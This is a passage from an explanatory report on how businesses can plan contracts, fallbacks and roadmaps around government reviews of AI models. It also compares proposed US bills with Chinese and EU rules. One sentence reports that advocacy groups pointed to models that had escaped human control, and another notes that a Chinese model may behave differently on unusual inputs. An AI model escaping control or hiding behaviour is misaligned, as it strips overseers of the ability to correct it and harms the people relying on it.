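- A Chinese model's behaviour and security can differ from an American model's in ways that ordinary tests may miss.
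- Developers in China copied abilities from American models by using fraudulent accounts to collect their answers.
- Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The two committee chairmen also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Their recommendations don't have the force of law.

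The objection about licences matters less for a fallback than for a model a firm hopes to keep upgrading, because a downloaded copy keeps working if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The committees themselves said that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because passing 300 refund tests doesn't prove that a model will behave the same way on unusual inputs. A firm can limit the damage by cutting the model off from the internet and letting it approve only small refunds.

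Procurement concerns may rule out a Chinese model before security concerns do. If one of the firm's retailers sells to federal agencies, the retailer's lawyers may refuse the model now, without waiting for Congress. Officials worried enough about hacking to delay an American model's release might also restrict a Chinese one in the same month, and the firm would lose its fallback when it needed it. Forrester warns that moving to a non-US supplier replaces one government risk with another.

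DoorDash's experience suggests that how a firm installs a model matters as much as where the model comes from. The company told the committees that it could leave most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. A firm with no federal or infrastructure clients can reasonably use a Chinese model as a fallback if it keeps the model that easy to remove. Other firms should first test American and European open models, even if these score slightly lower. (Verint rejected the American open models it tried, but newer ones may do better.)

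The sensible fallback for the customer-service firm is an older model from the same developer, then a rival's model, then staff for any refund that neither model can handle. Gartner similarly says that tasks requiring frontier-level ability may have to go back to people because a weaker model can't do them.

### Step 4: Write the delay into contracts

The firm needs to review its contracts with both its developers and its clients. Developers' standard terms usually offer customers little protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let Anthropic suspend access when the law prohibits the service. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences. Customers can leave at any time, but that helps only if they haven't paid in advance.

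A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly allows suspension when the law requires it. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, customers who want to leave must give notice within five business days of OpenAI notifying them. A firm that needs six weeks for full tests will have to decide from a much shorter set. Customers generally can't cancel a minimum spend they have committed to.

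If a developer never promised a model by a certain date, it doesn't breach its contract when the model is late, so the firm waiting for the model bears the delay unless it negotiates better terms. TechTarget advises companies to state in their contracts who bears a delay caused by a review, because neither side fully controls the timing.

It is harder to say whether a voluntary review legally excuses a missed obligation. Contracts often include a force majeure clause, which excuses failures caused by events outside a party's control. Anthropic's clause covers "circumstances beyond its reasonable control" and names no examples. An export-control letter with penalties fits that description well, but a voluntary review does not, because the developer could have refused it, at least on paper. The firm using the model had no say in either case, but its client could argue that after June 2026 everyone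 knew such delays were possible. Courts often read these clauses narrowly, so it is safer for a contract to name the event and state what happens if it occurs.

The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer to adapt.

| Issue | Contract | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviews | Both | "A Government Review Event is any government examination, request or order that delays, limits or ends access to a Model, whether or not the law required the Developer to comply. It is an event beyond the affected party's control." |
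| Delay | With clients | "The Supplier will deliver the Feature within 60 days after it gains access to the Model. If it has not done so by 30 September 2027, the Client may cancel the Feature and recover all fees paid for it." |
| Substitutes | With clients | "The Supplier may provide the Feature with any model that passes the Acceptance Tests in Schedule 2." |
| Notice | With developers | "The Developer will notify the Customer within 24 hours of learning that a Government Review Event affects a Model the Customer uses, unless the law forbids it." |
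| The old model | With developers | "The Developer will keep the Previous Model available on its current terms until 90 days after the general release of its replacement." |
| Termination | With developers | "If a Model is unavailable for 20 consecutive days, for any reason, the Customer may end the affected order, recover prepaid fees and owe no further minimum payments." |

The delay clause applies whatever the cause of the delay, because if it moved the date only for government delays, the firm would have to prove that officials were responsible, and the developer might not be free to confirm it. In return, the client gets a final date that limits how long it can be kept waiting.

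The substitution clause is probably the most useful one if a model is withdrawn. Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, a broadcast based on attorney Sergei Tokmakov's analysis, recommends describing a service by what it does, not by the name of the model. If the law makes a model unavailable, a supplier that promised that model by name may owe nothing, while one that promised a working function still has to provide it. This is good advice for the firm as a customer, but the firm is also a supplier, so it should promise its clients only what its fallback can deliver.

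A notice clause won't help if the government forbids the developer to tell customers anything. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, suggests also asking developers to state at signing that no export-control action is pending or threatened. It adds that contracts should settle whether new safety filters count as a material change in the service. Such a term would have mattered to customers whose coding work slowed down when Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier.

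Most small firms won't persuade a leading developer to change its terms, but they have more influence over their own client contracts, which usually contain the worst gap in protection. If the developer can suspend a model without owing anything, but the firm must pay its clients when the feature stops, the firm bears the whole loss. A lawyer can check for this by working out who would owe whom if the June shutdown happened again.

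### Step 5: Tie the roadmap to access

Hayes and colleagues advise against roadmap commitments that assume a new model will be available on launch day. A simple way to follow this is to write "six weeks after access" in the plan instead of "12 April". Access should mean the day the firm's own account first gets a response from the final version of the model, in the region and through the platform the firm will use for customers. This can be later than launch day because developers stage their rollouts.

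A firm that needs six weeks for testing also needs time to fix what the tests find. If repairs usually take a week and training clients' staff takes another, the firm should allow eight weeks. Its engineers can write the tests beforehand and run them on the current model, so that they don't spend the first two weeks after getting access to the new one deciding what to measure.

Some clients will insist on a calendar date. For them, the firm can add the allowance from its own probability estimates to the model's due date. In the earlier example, this gave 26 May for a model due on 1 March. The firm should not mention the hoped-for date in slides or sales calls, because clients will remember the earliest date they heard.

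A short hold can cause a long delay if it pushes a launch into a period when clients don't allow changes. Many online retailers stop changing their systems before Christmas. Suppose the firm expects a model on 13 September and plans to launch on 25 October, and its clients allow no changes from 1 November to 4 January. A 30-day hold would move the launch to 24 November, so the feature would have to wait until 5 January, 72 days late. The same hold would delay a launch planned for 25 August by only 30 days.

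In this step, the firm decides whether to wait for the new model at all. If the current model can handle refunds under $50, the firm can launch that part now and extend it later. When a team says nothing can ship until the new model arrives, it has usually bundled work that needs the model with work that doesn't.

### Step 6: Decide in advance what each warning will trigger

The firm should assign each warning to a named person and agree beforehand on what that person will do, because a warning is useful only if someone has to act on it.

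| Warning | Action |
|---|---|
| The developer announces a preview limited at the government's request | Tell affected clients and replace fixed dates with access-based ones |
| The model is two weeks late and has no new date | Start building a reduced version on the fallback model |
| A model in use gets a retirement date | Start testing a replacement that is already on sale |
| A credible report describes a serious jailbreak of a model in use | Rerun the fallback tests that day and postpone closing the old process |
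| The developer changes a model's filters or price | Repeat the tests and recalculate the cost per refund |
| Officials propose limits on a Chinese model in use | Take legal advice and prepare its replacement |
| More than 5% of requests to a model fail for ten minutes | Switch jobs that have an approved substitute and pause the others |

Businesses can act on weak evidence when the action takes little work. Rerunning the fallback tests after a jailbreak report takes a few hours, so it doesn't matter much if nine reports out of ten have no consequences. Building a reduced product takes far more work and should wait for stronger evidence.

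Public warnings would not have helped in June 2026, because Amazon's report was private and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. For most customers, only the last row of the table would have worked. The Commerce Department lifted its controls but reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments are secret, so customers can't judge whether Anthropic is close to breaking them.

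The customer-service firm should set its own rule for when to switch models automatically. Gartner warns against relying on Anthropic's automatic fallback to another Claude model, because the customer should decide for which jobs the change is acceptable. The firm can let a substitute model answer questions about opening hours without approval, but a person should approve the switch for refunds.

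### The first exercise: a model arrives 30 days late

*Fable and Mythos Return, Industry Questions Remain* (2026), from the security research firm IANS (unrelated to the news agency), recommends including model suspensions, access restrictions and price changes in exercises that test whether a business can keep operating. The customer-service firm could run the following exercise in an afternoon. Its details are invented.

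The firm expects a new model on 1 March 2027. On 24 February the developer announces a preview limited at the government's request and gives no date for general release. The first warning in the firm's table applies, so the account manager tells clients that the refund feature will come within 60 days of access. The largest client had insisted on a date, so its contract gives 26 May.

According to the list from step 1, only the refund feature needs the new model. The question-answering product runs on an older one and continues as before. During the wait, engineers collect 300 past refunds with known correct decisions and test the current model on them. They find it reliable for refunds under $50.

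On 15 March the model is two weeks late, so the firm starts building the reduced version, as set out in its table. The same day, the developer separately announces that it will retire the older model on 14 May. A planner who assumed the new model would replace it by then now has to check the dates.

General release comes on 31 March, and six weeks of tests end on 12 May. The firm meets its promise to the largest client with two weeks to spare, but finishes only two days before the retirement date. If the hold had lasted 33 days, the tests would have ended on 15 May and the question-answering product would have had no model. Through the exercise, the firm has found a fault in its plan, which it can fix by moving that product to a model already on sale in April.

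The contracts cost the firm nothing in this case. Without the 60-day clause, every retailer that had heard "12 April" could have complained, and some might have asked for money. The developer never promised a date, so the firm gets nothing from it.

### The second exercise: a model disappears overnight

The refund feature launched on 26 May and now decides 1,000 refunds a week. At 5:30 pm on Friday 16 July, requests to the model start to fail. Ten minutes later the engineer on duty gets an alert and finds a notice on the developer's status page that a government order has ended access. The notice doesn't say when access will return.

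The list shows one affected job, but managers soon report that their call summaries have stopped too. The supplier of the summary software used the same model and had never told the firm. The interruption does little harm, but the firm would have found this out sooner if it had asked the supplier in step 1.

The engineer pauses refunds first, because the model was partway through several hundred of them and a substitute that starts from the beginning could pay some shoppers twice. The firm avoids this if every refund has its own number and the payment system rejects any number it has already processed. A firm without that safeguard would have to compare the records by hand before restarting.

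The head of operations then approves the fallback, an older model that passed the tests for refunds under $50. It handles 700 of the week's refunds. The other 300 go to staff at about ten minutes each, or 50 hours a week. If the firm has kept two trained people who can each spare 25 hours a week, the queue doesn't grow. If it moved them to other jobs in June, 600 shoppers will be waiting by the end of the second week.

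The firm writes to clients on Saturday morning. It explains that a government order caused the interruption, lists which refunds will take longer and promises an update on Monday. The substitution clause allows the firm to use the older model, so clients can't claim that the switch breaches their contracts. Under standard terms, the developer owes the firm nothing. The 20-day termination clause wouldn't release the firm from a minimum commitment either, because the outage ends a day before the clause would apply.

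The firm removes the dates of two roadmap features that needed the withdrawn model, rather than guess when the model will return. At the end of the first week, it starts testing the rival's model on larger refunds in case the outage lasts.

Access returns on 4 August, after 19 days, with a new safety filter. Before switching back, the firm reruns its 300 refunds and finds that the model now refuses 12 of them, all involving suspected card fraud. It sends suspected fraud cases to staff and moves the rest back to the model over several days, starting with the smallest.

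## Judging proposals to make the review mandatory

At the start of December 2026, no federal law required a developer to submit a model for review before releasing it. Three bills in Congress would change that, and OpenAI, Anthropic and a group of senators have proposals of their own.

None of these proposals is likely to affect a launch in spring 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that Democrats will control Congress from January. But a new law will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

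### Who would test, and who could block a release

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system for advanced models and have independent verification organisations test them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

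The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, written by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers could use them. The government would set the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Evaluators who already know a model might need less time just before launch. But testing before internal use could cause delays earlier, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, so customers could wait longer for a better model even if every review finished on time.

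Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, relying on verification organisations rather than binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on the July version, but he hasn't formally joined the revision. The July version required developers to publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model before or when they released it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers could publish the report on launch day, so this duty would not delay releases. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model's training or deployment by emergency order, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The November revision adds a category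 of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which retells a Reuters report on the talks, says the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The senators had published no text, and by October a deal appeared far off, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

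OpenAI published a plan that would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory. Anthropic's draft bill would instead have the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, relying on TechCrunch). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Customers might still prefer a court case to the phone call that preceded the Fable 5 shutdown, because a case usually produces public filings and a reasoned decision.

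| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including those for internal use | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models, with duties that depend on the developer's size in the July version | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order in the July version |
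| Senate draft, September | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| OpenAI's plan | Frontier releases | CAISI, with private assessors | Release depends on the CAISI evaluation |
| Anthropic's draft | Models posing an imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The comparison in Transformer doesn't give the length of a review in days under any of the three bills, and it doesn't cover late testers or appeals. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under SAFE without describing it. A business would therefore need to check the bill texts for time limits before assuming that any of these proposals means a 30-day wait or an unlimited one.

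When each part of a bill takes effect also matters. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If SAFE became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. A developer that releases a major version every 75 days would release about seven in between. During that time, customers could suddenly lose a model under the new powers, before the regular tests that might make this less likely had begun.

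Other bills would move faster. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Energy Department start a testing programme within 90 days and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). But a regulator set up that quickly may not yet have enough staff to apply its rules.

### What happens on day 31

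A review deadline helps customers plan only if the developer can release the model when officials miss it. Suppose a law gives testers 30 days and they need 45. Customers know how long the review can delay the release if the law lets the developer go ahead on day 31, but not if the developer must still wait for approval.

A law could also set a deadline without specifying what happens if the agency misses it. Courts wouldn't necessarily treat the missed deadline as approval. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency didn't lose its power to act just because it had missed a statutory deadline. A developer can ask a court to order an overdue decision, but the case could easily take longer than the review.

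One drawback of automatic release is that the evaluation requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

A hypothetical example shows how quickly testers could fall behind. If five developers each release a major version every ten weeks, testers must complete 26 reviews a year. A team that needs four weeks per review can complete 13 a year, so two teams can keep up only if staff absences never delay a review and the models arrive at even intervals.

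Now suppose three models arrive in the same week. Two get a team at once, and the third waits 28 days. If models are released automatically after 30 days, testers have only two days with the third before it can go on sale. If the developer has to wait for the tests to finish, its customers wait 56 days. A third team would remove the wait for a team that week, but it would have little to do in quiet months. Unless the legislature pays for spare testers, busy periods will lead to either long waits or models released before testing is finished, whatever deadline the law sets.

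Either the government or private organisations could do the testing. OpenAI's plan assumes that private assessors will do it, but their industry would have to be built from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, given that there are roughly five frontier developers. MONITOR and FRONTIER both need private organisations to be ready. The July version of FRONTIER also requires the new office to license them, so licensing delays could hold up the first reviews.

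### Clocks that stop

A law also has to settle whether the review clock can stop, as it does in medical device reviews. Stopping it is reasonable when testers can't continue without something from the developer, such as a working copy of the model. Otherwise, a developer could get automatic release by responding slowly.

A deadline doesn't bind officials who can pause the review whenever they like. If they ask for more information on day 29 and the developer needs three weeks to answer, a 30-day review lasts 51 days. A second request could add another three weeks. A law could allow only one pause of at most 20 days, require a written reason for it, and keep the review going while the developer answers minor questions. Downstream users could then plan for at most 50 days in ordinary cases. Publishing the date of any pause would also let customers revise their plans, without disclosing any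 fault in the model.

The end point needs the same care. The June order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, but most businesses care about the date of general release. To be useful to them, a statute would have to set a deadline for general release instead of copying the order's wording.

### Small updates and public criteria

Suppose the five developers in the invented example also release 60 small updates a year. The regulator would need nearly seven test teams instead of two to give every update a full review, but only two and a half if a two-day check were enough for the small ones. A short route for minor updates would therefore also make reviews of major models more likely to finish on time.

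Someone has to decide which updates are minor, and the July version of FRONTIER leaves the definition of "substantial modification" to the new office, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. A rule based on version numbers would be easy to avoid. A better rule would let a developer declare an update minor if the model's scores on specified tests barely changed, with penalties for a false declaration. Security fixes should be released immediately and checked afterwards.

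A statute would also probably produce public rules. Federal agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations and consider comments before adopting them, with exceptions for military and foreign affairs. Officials could still keep the hacking tasks secret. Customers mainly need to know which developers and models the law covers, what triggers the review period and what counts as a failure.

The draft that preceded FRONTIER covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That is a simple public threshold, which a customer could check for many developers in a few minutes. Under the LessWrong post's reading of the July bill, the new office could later change the thresholds, so customers would have to keep checking.

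### Rules in China and Europe

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that uses a model internally, without offering it to the public in mainland China, is exempt.

In China, a business whose application calls a model already on file can usually register with the local internet regulator instead of going through the full process. By the end of 2024, Chinese authorities had reported 302 filed services and 105 registered applications or functions. These businesses must deal with the government directly, which the June order doesn't require in the United States, but they don't have to repeat the tests of the underlying model.

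China has also published some of its pass marks. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Some of those questions enforce political censorship, so a US law shouldn't copy the standard. But developers in China can try the test themselves before applying, which American developers can't do with the NSA's test.

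The associated algorithm filing has a time limit of 30 working days (about six weeks), which starts only when the regulator has complete documents. The 2023 rules set no comparable limit for the whole generative AI process. Regulators publish the date each service completed its filing but not the date the company applied, so we can't tell from the published dates how long each company waited.

The European Union lets developers release models without prior approval. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. It must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

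European customers therefore have no fixed review period to add to their schedules, but they can still lose access to a model after launch. The rules also limit the obligations of downstream users. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Very few businesses that fine-tune a frontier model will come close to that threshold.

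A ban on preapproval doesn't guarantee a launch date, because a regulator in Europe can cause a delay even without approval powers. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said it hadn't received enough information. Europeans got Bard about a month later. This was a privacy matter from before the AI Act, so it is weak evidence about waits under the new law.

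### How a mandatory window could help

The best argument for a mandatory window is that businesses already face holds without any of the protections a law could provide. In June, a bipartisan group of House members asked the Commerce Department about its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for the Fable 5 restrictions, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) shows that five Democratic senators were still asking in August which officials decide on releases and customer access. A software company with 40 employees has little chance of learning what members of Congress have to request by letter.

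A statute could settle those questions for everyone. It could apply the same time limit to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had very different experiences in June. Customers of both would know when the review started and the latest date it could end.

The benefit depends on whether the law sets a maximum wait or makes every model wait the full period. The customer-service firm in the earlier examples loses $40,000 for each week its refund feature is late, and pays a $200,000 penalty if the delay exceeds 30 days. The table applies different rules to the invented probabilities used earlier. Under a 30-day maximum, any delay that would have lasted longer ends on day 30.

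| Rule | Mean delay | Allowance for a 90% plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 15.3 days | 44 days | $127,000 |
| Review of up to 30 days, then automatic release | 10.2 days | 30 days | $58,000 |
| The same, but officials block 5% of models for 90 days | 13.2 days | 30 days | $85,000 |
| Every model waits an extra 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | $171,000 |

A 30-day maximum more than halves the firm's expected loss, but a compulsory 30-day wait raises it by about a third, even though the firm knows the date exactly and never pays the penalty.

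Even a mandatory review can be acceptable if it overlaps with the developer's own tests. In the earlier timeline, a 30-day review with this overlap delayed release by only 10 days, which would cost this firm about $57,000. The law would have to let the developer keep working on the model during the review and let testers start before the model is finished. The need for an early start is one point in favour of SAFE's evaluators inside companies.

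Supporters of mandatory testing also cite safety, which is a more important reason than punctuality. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, called for binding government standards and compulsory independent tests, pointing to models that had escaped human control. Downstream users would benefit only if the tests could find dangerous faults, and making tests compulsory does not ensure that they can.

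### How it could hurt

A mandatory window could make holds longer. Officials may have to explain themselves to Congress if they let a dangerous model through, but they won't face a hearing because a business's refund feature arrived a month late. They therefore have a reason to use all the time they get and to ask for more. Automatic release at the deadline counters this pressure, but many supporters of the bills would reject it. They would have some justification, since a model that could help someone attack a power grid shouldn't go on sale just because the test team was too busy to check it.

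One compromise is to let officials extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if a named senior official signs a finding that the model poses a specific danger. Routine reviews would end on time, and the government could still stop a model it had reason to fear. The regulator should have to report every extension publicly, so that businesses can see how often extensions happen.

A licensing law could also let politicians punish a company they dislike or reward one they like. This danger grows with the discretion officials have, so a law that bans "unacceptable" models is worse than one that specifies the harm and the evidence officials need. Supporters can reply that officials already have this influence. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for GPT-5.6. A law with written criteria and a quick appeal would leave less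 room for favouritism than an informal request does.

That reply is strong only if the new process replaces the old ones. If officials can approve a model under a new law and then cut off access to it with an export-control letter, customers will have to plan for both the review and the letter. A bill could require officials to use its own emergency procedure, with an expiry date and court review, before they restrict a reviewed model for American customers under any other law. This protection would help downstream users more than shortening the window by a few days.

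State laws raise a similar problem. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which the Transformer comparison calls a remarkable political shift. That's good news for people who expect weak federal rules, but businesses can't rely on a federal deadline to predict a launch date if a state can impose its own hold. In November, a report for California's governor proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect promised to start work on the recommendations in January. The September Senate draft would override state AI laws, which would give businesses a more reliable date, but residents of states with strict rules might lose protection.

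Developers worry about the information they would have to hand over. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that FRONTIER's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Customers have reason to worry too if testers could see their conversations with a model. A law could limit testers to artificial data, or require them to get a customer's consent before seeing real conversations.

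A US law could apply to any model sold to American customers, including Chinese ones, so mandatory review wouldn't automatically favour foreign developers in the US market. But the law would be hard to apply to open models, and companies abroad could still use new Chinese models while American ones were under review. As with the current holds, the harm would depend on how long the delay lasted and how large the American lead was.

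Chinese rivals can lose time too, because China has its own review for services offered to its public. But that doesn't help an American business competing in a country that has neither review, and Chinese developers can publish model weights abroad even while a domestic service is awaiting approval.

### The First Amendment

A law that stops a company from releasing a model until officials approve it might count as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it is published. American courts are very suspicious of such restraints. In a post on the main provisions of the 250-page draft bill that preceded FRONTIER, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed free expression among the issues it was likely to examine more closely.

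Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. People use models to write books and argue about politics, and users have an interest in receiving the answers. But the weights are a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and a model can also be a tool for breaking into computers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech. Other courts may disagree, particularly if a law concerns what a model can discuss.

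The closest precedent is a case about encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the rules lacked adequate procedural protections. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision. The opinion also relied heavily on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, an argument that fits model weights less well.

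If courts treated a model as speech, the details of the review deadline could decide whether the law survived. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly, prove their case there and block a film only briefly while awaiting the ruling. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), it struck down parts of a licensing scheme for adult businesses because the scheme didn't effectively limit how long officials could take to decide. Courts don't require all of these protections when a law is unrelated to content, so a rule aimed only at a model's hacking ability would be more likely to survive than one aimed at its opinions.

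By this standard, Anthropic's draft would probably be the easiest proposal to defend, because the government has to persuade a judge before it can block a release. A licensing system such as MONITOR's would be harder to defend if it lacked a firm deadline or a quick appeal. Congress could reduce the legal risk by limiting reviews to specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and forbidding officials to consider a model's political views. A rule like China's, under which regulators judge ideology, would almost certainly fail.

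Other parts of a bill could face constitutional challenges. Private testing organisations can gather evidence, but a government official should make the final decision, because courts object when Congress gives regulatory power to private bodies. Developers could also claim compensation if the government disclosed their trade secrets.

Customers might have a claim too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive political mail from abroad. A business or a reader cut off from a model could try to extend that reasoning, but a court would have to accept the comparison, and the model would probably be back on sale or out of date by the time the court ruled.
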